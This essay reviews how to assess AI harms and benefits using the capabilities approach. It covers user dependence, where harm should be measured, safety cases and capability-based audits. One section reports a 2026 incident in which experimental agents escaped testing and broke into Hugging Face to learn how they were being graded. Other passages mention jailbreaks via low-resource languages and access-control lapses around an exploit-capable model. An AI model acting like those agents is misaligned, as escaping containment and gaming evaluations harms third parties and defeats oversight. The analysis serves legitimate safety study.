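In other cases the reply depends on how far the AI system resembles a calculator, which is cheap, almost never wrong and easy to replace with another, and goes on working whatever happens to its maker. Suppose a translator can do 10 pages a day alone and 14 with an AI service. After two years with it she can do only 7 alone. If the service works on a share p of her days, her average output is

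14p + 7(1 − p)

which is more than 10 whenever p is above 3/7, or about 43%. On average, then, she gains from relying on the service even if it is down half the time. This is a strong point in favour of the calculator reply. But an average is little comfort to someone whose work can't wait, such as a doctor with a patient on the table.

Becoming dependent on the service also raises the price a supplier can charge. At the start, the translator would pay at most the value of 4 pages a day, because she could go back to doing 10 without the service. Two years later, she would pay up to the value of 7. If the only supplier charges her that much, she keeps the income from 7 pages and is worse off than before she first used the service. Competition protects her if she can switch suppliers, but switching is harder when the first one holds her glossaries and all her past work.

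She also has to notice when the translation is wrong. Many people check only whether a calculator's answer is roughly the right size, and this is usually enough. But a wrong translation or a faulty program can look fine, and the programmers who learned Trio with AI were weakest at the skill needed to catch such faults. Bastani and colleagues mention that the American aviation regulator advised pilots to use autopilot less, so that they could still fly when it failed. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, so its users get less practice at finding them.

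Reliance also changes the stakes. London and Heidari argue that a person creates a high-stakes situation whenever she comes to depend on a system for something critical to her basic entitlements or her plans, because its faults can then do her serious harm. This can happen even outside the subjects people usually call high-stakes, such as medicine or disaster relief. In the first month with the shopping assistant, a fault means an extra trip to the shop. Two years later, its owner may no longer keep a list or remember which foods clash with her medicine, and the same fault could put her in hospital. The software and its purpose have not changed, but an assessment made on the day she installed it would have correctly rated the risk as low.

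### What satisfied users can tell an assessor

Users' reports that the system helps them are weak evidence of benefit, and so is the number who keep using it.

People can misjudge what they have learned. In Bastani's study, students who had used the plain chatbot did worse on the exam but did not think they had, and those who had used the tutor version thought they had done better when they had not. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study judged their learning more accurately than these students did. Both groups of programmers reported high enjoyment, but the group without AI rated its learning higher, and some in the AI group said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

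Continued use is even harder to interpret. The translator is more likely to keep paying after two years than after two weeks, partly because she has more to lose by stopping. The company could not tell from her renewal whether the service had become more useful to her or her alternatives had become worse.

These are mistakes and costs rather than adaptive preferences, which would be changes in what she wants or expects. Suppose a man can reach his benefits office only through a chatbot. At first he is angry that nobody will look at his case. After two years he has stopped expecting anyone to, and in a survey he gives the chatbot four stars out of five. His rating has gone up although he can do nothing he couldn't do before. Sen made the same point about people in much harsher conditions.

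There is little direct evidence of how often people who use AI get used to having few options. The experiments on learning lasted from minutes to a few sessions, which is too short for this to happen. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies published up to the end of 2024. Of these, 768 dealt with well-being, but hardly any of those examined how people feel about their lives or how AI affects their thinking.

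Discounting what users say is also risky, because anyone who thinks he knows better can call a preference adaptive. The man may really like the chatbot, perhaps because clerks used to be rude to him. An assessor who dismisses his four-star rating and has the chatbot removed for his own good is being paternalistic and may well be wrong. It is safer to find out what he would choose if he had more options, for example by offering him an appointment with a clerk. If he still uses the chatbot, that choice is much better evidence of what he prefers than his rating was.

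Liu and colleagues want AI systems to behave more like good mentors, who sometimes decline to help. A school can reasonably choose such a system for its pupils, but an adult who asks an AI system to do a sum usually wants the answer. A company could show her how well she does without help and let her decide whether she minds. Some chatbots already let her choose by offering a learning mode that she can switch on. But if students can't tell that they are learning less, many who would benefit from this mode may never switch it on.

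### The freedom to decline

The man's sister has a different benefits office, which offers both a chatbot and a counter with a clerk. She uses the chatbot because it is quicker. Both of them have renewed their benefits through a chatbot, so they have achieved the same functioning, but only she could have done it another way. Adoption figures do not show this difference, and they look best where people have no choice. If the sister's office closed its counter, the share of claimants using the chatbot would rise to 100%.

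Being able to decline AI is a capability in its own right, and people have it only if they can use it in practice. Whether they can depends on conversion factors such as working hours. A legal right to speak to a person is of little use to someone who has to wait three hours on the phone during her shift. A staffed counter matters most to people who read poorly, have no smartphone or have a case that fits none of the chatbot's categories. It also helps people who are content with the chatbot, because an organisation has more reason to treat them well if it knows they can leave. It is also harder for a company to demand private data in return for an essential service when people have another way to get that service.

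The case for keeping an alternative to an AI system is strongest where a refusal or an error could push somebody below a capability threshold, for instance by cutting off her income or medical care. Not every use of AI needs an alternative, because few people have reason to care whether software sorted their post, a hospital may not be able to run two versions of every procedure, and keeping an alternative available costs money that could be spent on something else.

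An alternative to an AI system is only as good as the people who provide it. A patient who prefers a colonoscopy without AI gains little if her doctor has stopped looking carefully. One person's loss of skill then reduces what another can do. A benefits office that keeps a staffed counter needs clerks who can decide cases without the software, so it has to give them some cases to decide that way.

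## Should harm be judged from the model or from the system in its setting?

An assessor who examined only the shopping assistant's software would have missed its owner's growing dependence on it. The *unit of assessment* is what an assessor judges for harm or benefit, which can be the model, the system built around it, or the system in its setting. The evidence from clinics, courts and workplaces favours including the setting, because the same system affected different people differently. But a company about to release a general-purpose model doesn't yet know who will use it or what for, and some of the people it might hurt will never use it.

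### Cause, measurement and prevention

People debating the unit of assessment often merge three questions that can have different answers: what causes a harm, where people can best measure it, and where they can best prevent it.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells parents how much fever syrup to give a child. It gives the correct dose in milligrams, but the cup that comes with the syrup measures millilitres, and some parents get the conversion wrong and give too much. The overdoses happen because the chatbot and the cup use different units, so changing either unit would prevent them. An assessor who checked only the chatbot's answers would find no errors. To measure the harm, she would have to watch parents pour the syrup. Yet the easiest way to prevent it may be to have the chatbot answer in millilitres, which changes the system but not the setting.

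The American health algorithm discussed earlier was itself at fault, but testers needed records of patients' illnesses to find that out. In the Thai clinics, a strict image check and poor light together caused the rejections, and the researchers reduced the harm without changing either.

An argument about what causes a harm may not settle where to prevent it or how to find it. The model may be the best place to prevent a harm that the setting helps to cause. And a harm that developers could easily fix in the model may be impossible to find by testing the model.

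### The case for including the setting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with few exceptions, safety questions are meaningful only when a context is specified. One of their examples is phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The attacker might email an employee about an urgent deadline on a project she is really working on and ask her to click a link. The text is an ordinary work email. The malicious part is the linked web page, which the model isn't given when it writes the email, so a developer could stop it from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails.

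The argument depends on the model being unable to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so that it has to treat them alike. A blanket refusal then loses the value of all the harmless requests. If one in every 1,000 requests for an urgent work email came from a fraudster (an invented figure), refusing them all would turn away 999 honest users to stop one fraudster, who could still write the email himself.

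Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concern ordinary biology. A propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories and then add the misleading context himself. This can work better than lying. They cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A model also cannot detect whether the essay it is writing is homework.

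They therefore want most defences against misuse to lie outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also see promise in monitoring by the company that runs the model, because hundreds of requests from one account reveal more about its owner's purpose than any single request. This monitoring is part of the system, so the developer may still control some of the defences outside the model.

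Narayanan and Kapoor admit some exceptions. Sexual images of children are wrong whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. Copyrighted text that a model has memorised is another exception. They also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model has no way to check for consent. That case therefore fits their rule, but many developers still make their models refuse all nude images. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is worthwhile because it inconveniences users far less than refusing to write emails would. So a developer can have good reason to prevent a harm in the model even when the model lacks the context to recognise it.

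A law teacher who commented on the essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, thought the essay's title was overstated. The teacher argued that a technology's properties matter, because governments regulate aircraft and drugs to make them safe in ordinary use, apart from any malicious use. The objection is fair, but "ordinary use" already describes a setting. Engineers rate a metal rod for a given load, duration and temperature range, and may accept it for one use and reject it for another.

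*Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses the example of a rod rated for a particular use to argue that language models lack any such specification. Testers can look for known faults, but they have no standard that a model could pass or fail. The post calls a model unsafe if its developer releases it without saying what people can safely use it for and checking that it meets a standard for that use. One reader replied that a rod is equally safe whether or not a standard exists, although it would be foolish to build an unrated one into a car. That is true of the rod, but a company deciding whether to release a model can act only on what it knows, so the missing specification still matters.

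*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers, which assessors can work on at the same time. For misinformation, the first layer measures how often the system produces false statements. The second examines whether people believe them, which may depend on who the users are and whether the application labels AI-made content. The third examines effects on society, such as a loss of trust in the news, which depend partly on whether a country has fact-checkers and other sources people rely on. The first layer covers both the model and the system, and the other two cover different parts of the setting.

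The third layer can reveal harms that are too small to detect in a trial. Suppose a chatbot makes each user 0.1 percentage points more likely to believe a false rumour. In a trial with 1,000 users, this would add about one believer, which nobody could distinguish from chance, but among a billion users it would add a million.

Weidinger and colleagues call first-layer tests "critical, but insufficient". Most of the safety evaluations of generative AI they collected in October 2023 belonged to that layer, and few dealt with users or society. They also concede that developers may not learn a system's direct effects on society until after its release, although forecasts and experience with similar technologies can give some early indication.

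Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, consider an algorithm that a government agency uses to find possible welfare fraud. Researchers have proposed several mathematical measures of fairness that conflict with one another, so the agency has to know which people are most vulnerable before it can choose one. Even with a good measure, the fairness of the outcome also depends on whether officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or about avoiding false accusations, and whether claimants can appeal to someone independent.

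Suppose the algorithm wrongly flags 100 honest claimants in each of two agencies. One agency phones them to ask for a missing document, while the other stops their payments at once and takes six months to hear an appeal. A test of the algorithm would give the same result for both agencies, but the second could leave people unable to pay for food or rent, and so below Nussbaum's threshold for bodily health.

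Narayanan and Kapoor leave reliance on flawed legal or medical advice outside their argument, and say that it makes sense to study models for these harms. It does, since some of the errors come from the model itself, but the setting also matters. In the British experiment with medical scenarios, models that recognised nearly every condition when tested alone did not help people recognise more of them. The case for looking beyond the model is therefore stronger for advice than Narayanan and Kapoor allowed.

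### The case for judging the model

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its context, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. He thinks finding the best place to intervene takes skill and careful thought. His point is about prevention, where the two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing and aligning models is not useless. The case for starting with the model is strongest when someone must measure a risk before release.

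Nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model. Combining 200 occupations, 50 languages and three levels of user skill gives 30,000 settings, and a team that spent a week on each would need 577 years. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a smaller version of this problem with an electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one to every wheel or use them only at the back, and analysing all the possible arrangements is harder than analysing one actual design. The paper takes this as a reason to assess components in context, but a chatbot that anyone can use for any purpose never has a final design to analyse.

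Testers can still learn something about all 30,000 settings from the model. If it cannot help even an expert who has the best available tools make a biological weapon, it cannot help anyone make one in any setting. But a model that could help may still do no damage if nobody who wants such a weapon has a laboratory. One commenter on the Alignment Forum post thinks that only applications of a model can be unsafe, but still accepted a negative result of this kind. In the commenter's view, tests of GPT-4 had shown that it was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways unless someone built it into a system that was already dangerous.

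A negative result is only as reliable as the testing behind it. McDermid and colleagues doubt that anyone can argue convincingly that a model is unable to do something without understanding how it works, and such understanding seems unrealistic for a network with millions or billions of weights. Testers may also have missed a capability because they used poor tools or gave up too soon.

Some decisions have to be made before there is evidence from real settings. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them or watch what people do with them. The defences outside the model that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer also have to be in place by the time the weights are published. Email scanners have existed for decades, but a small hospital may have no defence ready against a new kind of cyberattack.

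The people whom such an attack hurts are often not users. Bad medical advice harms a patient only if she reads it, believes it and acts on it, and conversion factors affect each of those steps. A patient whose hospital loses its records has taken none of them. The attacker is a user, and his skill used to matter a great deal, but it matters less as a model does more of the work. With every term equal to 0 or 1,

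attack succeeds = target is vulnerable × (the larger of attacker's skill and automation)

where automation is 1 if the model can carry out the attack by itself. It then makes no difference whether the attacker has any skill, just as a voice interface made literacy irrelevant to understanding the health adviser. Testers can measure automation before release without knowing who the attackers will be. The target's vulnerability remains in the formula, so the setting still affects how much damage follows.

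Assessing each setting separately can also hide a fault in a shared model that may affect several companies' products at once. McDermid and colleagues ask what would happen if the booking systems for every kind of transport failed together. An airline that assessed only its own system might reasonably assume that stranded passengers could take a train, but the same fault could also stop train bookings if the railway's system was built on the same model.

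Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want hard limits on what a model will do in the most dangerous cases, even when people deliberately try to get round those limits. They treat this as a separate goal from alignment, which often depends on context and on what people prefer. Developers can impose such limits by leaving material out of the training data, by altering the trained network, or by adding safeguards that check the model's inputs, outputs and actions. Limits made through the training data or the network stay with the model when someone copies it, although someone with the weights may be able to undo them with further training. The added safeguards are part of the system around the model, so a copied model can run without them.

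### When the setting changes the ranking

An assessor who ignores the setting may choose the wrong system. Suppose system A causes 2 harms per 1,000 uses in one setting and 10 in another, while system B causes 5 in both. If a share p of all use takes place in the first setting, A's average is

2p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 8p

which is below 5 only when p is above 5/8, or 62.5%.

| Share of use in the first setting | Harms per 1,000 uses, A | Harms per 1,000 uses, B |
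|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 5 |
| 62.5% | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 5 |

A would do better in a laboratory test that resembled the first setting, and B would do better in one that resembled the second. A buyer who knew about both settings could get better results by using A in the first and B in the second than by using either system alone. If use were split evenly between the settings, the average would be 3.5.

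The average also hides who bears the harm. When 90% of use is in the first setting, A looks much safer than B, but people in the second setting suffer 10 harms per 1,000 uses, twice as many as they would with B. Capability theorists treat each person as an end, so they would want to know who those people are and whether they could have B instead.

System C causes 2 harms per 1,000 uses in the first setting and 4 in the second, while system D causes 5 and 9. Even in its worse setting, C causes fewer harms per use than D does in its better one, so an assessor could rank C above D without knowing how much each will be used in either setting. A good test of the models might be enough to reject D.

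She would still need to know the setting to say how much harm C will do. The amount matters because buyers can also choose to have no AI system. If staff without AI cause 3 harms per 1,000 cases in both settings, C causes fewer harms than they do in the first setting and more in the second. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of comparison to assess "marginal risk", the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

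Few studies test several systems in several places, so it is hard to say how often rankings reverse in practice. In the local test of eye-screening systems in India, the weakest system missed about four in ten cases, which probably makes it a poor choice anywhere. Reversals are more likely when two systems perform similarly overall but fail for different reasons, for example when one makes more errors on dim photographs and the other on cloudy eyes.

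### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli work on safety engineering at the University of York. They call the testing of general-purpose models "upstream" safety, and the older practice of assessing a product where people will use it "downstream" safety. Their example of downstream safety is a humanoid robot. In a care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers have to limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need a reliable way to disable it before working on it. An assessor who examined the robot alone wouldn't know which safeguard it needed.

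Upstream and downstream testers are also used to very different failure rates. Upstream tests may find that tens of percent of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeed, while downstream engineers may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million operations. McDermid and colleagues say the upstream rates seem very far from acceptable, but add that what is acceptable depends on the context of use, which upstream frameworks mostly leave out.

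They want upstream findings to feed into downstream analysis. Upstream researchers know, for instance, that models often perform worse when conditions differ from those in their training data. An engineer who plans to take a self-driving car from France to Germany can use this to ask whether the road signs differ, and whether signs that look the same also have the same meaning and the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them. She can then work out whether any difference could put the car on an unsafe path.

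Safety engineers also use prompt words such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than" to think of faults. For the pharmacy's chatbot, an omission might be failing to say that a very young baby needs a doctor. Commission might be suggesting a dose for a child who needs none. "Too much" could be an overdose caused by a misplaced decimal point, and "other than" could be the wrong medicine. Upstream tests could show how often the model makes each mistake. The pharmacy would then have to find out which mistakes parents notice.

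A *safety case* brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. McDermid and colleagues sketch one with four linked parts. The first two cover the general-purpose model and a model trained for the specific purpose. The third covers the wider system, including human oversight, and the fourth covers ethics, including whether the people affected accept the balance of risks and benefits. A hospital could take the first part from the developer and supply evidence about its own nurses and referrals.

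This division of labour suits a hospital that adapts a model for one purpose. It works less well when people use a chatbot directly, because no downstream organisation exists to write the rest of the argument. The methods also need development, because engineers do most of this analysis by hand, and McDermid and colleagues consider manual analysis impossible at the scale and speed of general-purpose AI.

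### Two events of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company decided to give access only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos preview* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also very good at finding flaws but much less effective at creating exploits for them.

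The decision partly supports both views. Anthropic identified the danger from the model's performance before any general release, which supports measuring some risks in the model. It then reduced the danger by controlling who could use the model, which is part of the setting. The delay should also change the setting by giving software companies time to repair flaws that attackers could otherwise use.

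Restricting access to a model is only as effective as the security of the organisations that have access. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, relays a Bloomberg report that a small group got into Mythos Preview through a contractor's employee who had legitimate access. The group was apparently not using the model for cybersecurity. No test of the model would have revealed this weakness in access control.

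Some security practitioners doubt that the model mattered so much. O'Connor and Roccia say in *Mythos* that people could already do such work with other models and should pay more attention to the workflow around them. If they are right, testers who compare bare models will overestimate the difference between an old model and a new one, and should give both the best available workflow before deciding that only the new one is dangerous. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, accept that the danger is real but object to leaving such decisions to the developer's own judgement.

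Anthropic later separated the model from the system more clearly. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, the company describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1, the public version, declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to other models. Mythos 5.1 relaxes those safeguards for vetted defenders and researchers. Any difference in risk between the two must come from the safeguards and the users, so testing the model alone could not reveal it.

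The other event happened in July 2026, before the models had reached any customer. The Straits Times reports in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) that experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet during testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, add that hundreds of agents took part and broke in to find out how the evaluation was grading them. California alleges that OpenAI tested the technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI answers that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge.

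Many AI safety researchers saw the break-in as a failure of alignment, meaning that training had not produced models that behave as intended. Security practitioners mostly blamed missing precautions. Both can be right about the cause, since the attack needed agents that would attempt it and barriers that failed to stop them. Kapoor and Narayanan side mainly with the security practitioners on prevention. They say that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the incident, and that further spending on control is likely to achieve more than further spending on alignment. But they don't expect today's methods to be enough for more capable agents.

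The incident also complicates the idea of testing a model by itself. Testers have to give an agent tools, instructions and a computer to run on, and these form a setting of their own. At OpenAI, the harm began in that setting. A laboratory therefore has to assess the risks of its tests as well as those of release.

Several assumptions behind the 2024 argument hold less well now. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, in which a person supplies the bad purpose and hides it from the model. Nobody had to hide a purpose from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Agents also see more context. An agent that writes an email and builds the fraudulent web page has much better evidence of the email's purpose than a model that only writes the email, although a careful criminal could still give the two jobs to separate agents.

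Their estimate of cyber risk is also dated. In 2024 they reported that open models' ability to help people find software flaws automatically added little risk. They were judging the models of the time, and their method requires a new comparison for models that can find and exploit thousands of serious flaws.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge related mistakes in *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They now say they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly models could improve at cybersecurity. The 2024 essay has a similar gap, because it mostly covers harm from what people do with a model after release.

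Other parts of the 2024 essay have held up better. It recommended that testers stop asking whether people can misuse a model, since they always can, and instead look for new abilities that require new defences, with automated hacking as the main example. Anthropic found such abilities in Mythos Preview. The essay also warned that developers have an incentive not to look, because they would have to admit what they found. Anthropic looked and published its findings, but one company's decision doesn't remove the incentive.

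### Which unit suits which harm

Testing the model alone is enough when the output is wrong in itself, as with sexual images of children. It is also enough to rule out a severe harm in every setting, if skilled testers have given the model the best tools available. A developer that plans to publish the weights should judge the model without its outside safeguards, because other people can run it without them.

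An assessor has to examine at least the system to judge harms that depend on safeguards, tools or permissions. These harms include a dangerous answer that a filter would have blocked and a message that an agent sends from its user's account without asking. A model that is harmless when it can only write text may be dangerous when it can spend money or run programs.

For most effects on people's capabilities, an assessment is adequate only if it includes the setting. The setting includes whether a claimant can appeal, whether a patient can get to the clinic she is referred to after her result, and whether a translator can still work when her AI service is down. It also matters for screening software, risk scores and any other system whose effect depends on what an official or employer does with its output. Testing the model can reveal errors in these systems, but it cannot establish how those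 errors affect people.

Judging the harm a model could do through cyberattacks requires assessing both the model and its setting. A developer can test the model to decide whether to delay its release. Estimating the damage also requires knowing which hospitals and companies have patched their software, and their technicians are responsible for much of the prevention.

Model tests are usually cheaper than field studies, so it makes sense to do them first and reject systems that fail badly. If the pharmacy's chatbot passes, a field study is still needed to observe how parents measure out the syrup.

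## Assessing an AI system by its effect on capabilities

Suppose the pharmacist wants to find out what her fever-syrup chatbot enables parents to do. She first chooses the capability to assess, which is the ability to treat a child's fever safely at home. She then works out whom the chatbot affects, including the children, who never use it, and parents without smartphones, who used to phone her and now get a recording. Next she lists the conversion factors a parent needs to benefit, such as reading skill, knowledge of the child's weight and a way to measure millilitres. She compares what parents can do with the chatbot to what they could do without it. Finally, she changes whatever prevents parents from treating the fever safely, which may be the chatbot's wording or the cup that comes with the bottle.

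*Creating Digital Health Technology for Gender Equity* also has designers begin by asking which capabilities they want to expand, and for whom. Designers who skip these questions may test a product only on people like themselves. Jacobs (2020), in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, describes a soap dispenser in a public toilet whose infrared sensor could not detect darker skin. Its designers had not meant to exclude anyone, but they had overlooked skin tone as a conversion factor.

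Assessors can also easily forget to compare the system with the alternative. Suppose 80% of parents measure the right dose with the chatbot. That is a gain if 60% do so with the printed leaflet, but a loss if 90% do.

### A tool that chooses who gets meals

Ratti and Graves turn their question about presupposed conversion factors into an audit a company does of its own product. Their example is an imaginary company that delivers meals to people with diabetes. The company agrees on criteria with health-care providers and whoever pays for the care, and an AI tool then searches electronic health records for the patients most likely to benefit.

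Before the audit, someone has to decide which capability the tool should expand and what patients need for that to happen. Ratti and Graves take health from Nussbaum's list, but they understand it as the opportunity to take responsibility for one's own health, which involves more than good blood test results. Delivering food is therefore not enough, because adults choose what they eat and a patient who dislikes the meals can leave them uneaten.

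In the first of the audit's four steps, the developers write a detailed account of how they built the tool. Assumptions about patients can enter at every stage of development. When the developers define the problem, they may assume that patients have a freezer and a microwave. Lacking transport to a shop with healthy food, unlike lacking these appliances, makes a patient a good candidate for deliveries, so developers who leave transport out of the criteria may pass over people whom the meals would help most.

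When the developers gather data, they will be tempted to use only the records that export cleanly and to drop those that exist as scanned pages, because software that converts scans to text leaves gaps and mistakes. Dropping the scans saves a lot of work, but they may come from underserved areas, and the tool would then be trained on little data about the people who live there.

Clean records have gaps too. Suppose three patients' records have no blood-sugar result for the past year. One patient has no transport to the clinic, one ignores her doctor's advice, and one tests herself carefully at home but has never reported the results. A program that fills each gap with the average result will treat them alike, although they need different things and the third may need nothing.

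Later stages carry similar risks. Developers often compress many variables into a few, which can lose information about access to health care because that access depends on several of them. They may also judge the programme's success by patients' own blood-sugar tests, which assumes knowledge that few people have.

In the second step, an auditor chooses search terms, and software uses them to find passages in the developers' account that discuss or presuppose conversion factors. In the third step, ethicists or social scientists inside the company study those passages and compare them with what patients need in order to benefit. They can also use statistical fairness tests to check whether the tool leaves out particular groups. In the fourth step, they meet the developers, perhaps in a workshop, to discuss how to change the design.

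The search is the weakest part of the audit. Software can find the word "freezer" in a document, but developers who take freezers for granted have no reason to mention them. The auditors therefore have to bring their own list of conversion factors and check which ones the documents omit. None of the four steps requires the auditors to ask a patient, who could quickly tell them about the freezer. Ratti and Graves propose the audit but report no trial of it on a real product.

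### Who chooses the capabilities

Jacobs turned Oosterlaken's idea of capability sensitive design into a more definite procedure by combining Nussbaum's list with value sensitive design, an established method for building moral values into technology. Jacobs applies it to a hypothetical therapy chatbot for people with depression or anxiety. Six of Nussbaum's ten capabilities seem relevant, including health, affiliation and play. The designers discuss them with users, therapists, families and others affected, build a prototype, and ask the same people whether it works for them. They look for conversion factors such as whether a user can put her feelings into words, whether her community attaches shame to mental illness, and whether she has somewhere private to type.

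Designers turn a capability into a requirement by first stating a norm. For example, the capability of affiliation supports the norm that people should be able to have confidential conversations, which leads to a requirement to encrypt chats so that nobody else can read them. But the capability of health supports the norm that professionals should guide people with mental illness, which leads to a requirement that professionals monitor the same chats.

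Nussbaum does not allow one central capability to be traded for another, so Jacobs looks for a design that serves both. The chatbot could keep the encryption and add a panic button, ask for an emergency contact, or begin with a test that directs severely ill people to a human. These ideas are sensible, but they also depend on conversion factors, since a panic button, for example, helps only someone who is willing to press it in a crisis.

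Jacobs and IJsselsteijn (2021), in *Bridging the Theory-Practice Gap*, interviewed nine design experts about the method's strengths and weaknesses. The interviews test whether designers find the method usable, but not whether users end up better off. *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations* applies the method to mental-health chatbots and adds the capability of "epistemic participation", which is roughly being able to contribute what one knows and have others take it seriously. A chatbot could undermine this capability without giving any wrong answers, for instance by steering every conversation back to its script.

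Other researchers would let the people affected choose the capabilities. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) propose a method called PACT for projects described as "AI for social good". They observe that the phrase is vague enough to cover a contact-tracing app that helps public health but threatens privacy. Adding up benefits would not show whether such an app is good, because the total can rise while a minority loses. They want members of the affected community to be partners throughout a project and to decide which opportunities it should expand.

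Members of a community may disagree, however. With the Indian silk-reeling machine, the men who wanted the women to work at home came from the same villages as the women who liked the reeling centres. A participatory project that consulted only the most prominent villagers would have produced the same machine. Bondi and colleagues recognise that people's views will conflict, and they insist that a project should empower every member of the community. The women could at least appeal to that requirement if a project ignored them.

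Nigatu and Talat (2024), in *A Capabilities Approach to Studying Bias and Harm in Language Technologies*, make a similar proposal for languages that researchers have neglected. They worry that developers who adapt English-language systems for other languages will carry over the harms too, including harms already controlled in English. They cite a study in which users bypassed GPT-4's safeguards by writing in languages with little training data. Translating an English safety test would not solve the problem, because the test covers only the harms that English speakers thought of. Nigatu and Talat would instead ask a community what it needs, what stops its members from using a technology, and which harms nobody is measuring.

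A conversion factor is usually defined as something that affects whether a person has a capability in the first place. Defining it instead as something that affects whether a capability becomes a functioning could mislead an assessor. Under that definition, a woman whose disability keeps her off the bus has a capability that she fails to realise, and the assessor might mistake her for somebody who prefers to walk.

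*CARE* is the only one of these frameworks that includes a user study. Its researchers chose eight of Nussbaum's ten capabilities as relevant to reproductive health, leaving out play and other species. They then asked 12 people, aged 18 to 62, to research a question such as whether birth control causes depression. Each person spent up to ten minutes with each of three tools: Google Search, ChatGPT running GPT-4o mini, and Layla's Got You, an older chatbot that matches keywords to fixed replies.

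The same feature helped some people and hindered others. Google's list of sources gave participants control over what to believe, but several found it too much to read. ChatGPT gave them something they could act on, but its confident tone discouraged them from checking it. One participant knew she should not trust it much, yet said "because it's given to me so confidently, I do trust it". Another, who was sceptical of AI, asked it for statistics and wanted to check the sources. This participant, who is non-binary, used Google's list to find organisations that openly support people like them.

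The framework's "sociotechnical" conversion factors include design features such as an answer's confident tone. Under the usual definitions, tone is part of the resource, so the new category makes it harder to distinguish a tool from the conditions for using it. The category is still useful in practice because a designer can change an answer's tone much more easily than a user's education.

The study had only twelve participants, and only three researched each question, which is too few to show that profession, gender or experience with AI caused the differences. The participants were also highly educated and used the tools in English. *CARE* claims that all three tools would pass conventional tests of usability and accuracy, but the researchers ran no such tests, and an ordinary usability test would surely have caught a chatbot that keeps repeating itself. The finding that one design can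 have opposite effects on two people is more convincing, and an average rating would hide this difference.

| Framework | Who chooses the capabilities | What assessors examine | Test on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratti and Graves | The company's auditors, from Nussbaum's list | How design decisions treat conversion factors | None reported |
| Jacobs | Designers and people affected, starting from Nussbaum's list | Whether a prototype meets requirements derived from capabilities | Hypothetical case only |
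| Bondi and colleagues | The affected community | Whether a project expands and equalises opportunities | Offers guiding questions rather than a trial |
| Nigatu and Talat | The language community | Whether people can use a technology, and which harms existing tests miss | None |
| *CARE* | The researchers, from Nussbaum's list | What users feel able to know, decide and do | 12 people |

### Options that nobody takes

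The *CARE* researchers recorded what people did and said during an hour-long session but did not follow them to a clinic. Even that would have shown only what each person chose. Measuring capabilities is difficult mainly because researchers cannot observe the options people leave unused, and it is even harder for a product that doesn't exist yet. Kimhur and Janssen say this is why work with capabilities in design research often remains more conceptual than empirical.

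A simple formula shows what is missing:

share who do something = share who are able to × share of those who choose to

Suppose 30% of the patients who are offered the diabetes meals eat them regularly. Perhaps only 30% have somewhere to store and heat them, and all of these people eat them. Or perhaps everyone could eat them and 70% prefer to cook. The company should help with freezers in the first case and leave people alone in the second, but its delivery records would look the same.

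The most direct remedy is to ask patients whether they could have eaten the meals if they had wanted to and, if not, what stopped them. Their answers can understate or overstate their options. A patient may not know that her clinic lends out small freezers, or she may count on a helpline she has never tried to reach. Someone used to having few options may also say that nothing is stopping her. An assessor can check some of the answers by asking a few people who say they could do something to try it. Mistaken beliefs are still worth recording, because an option a patient doesn't know about is of little use to her.

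Researchers can also compare groups. If 60% of patients eat the meals in one town and 30% in another, and people in both towns like the meals equally well, the share who are able to eat them must be half as large in the second town. This conclusion depends on the assumption about taste, because patients in the second town may be just as able to eat the meals but prefer the food of better local cooks.

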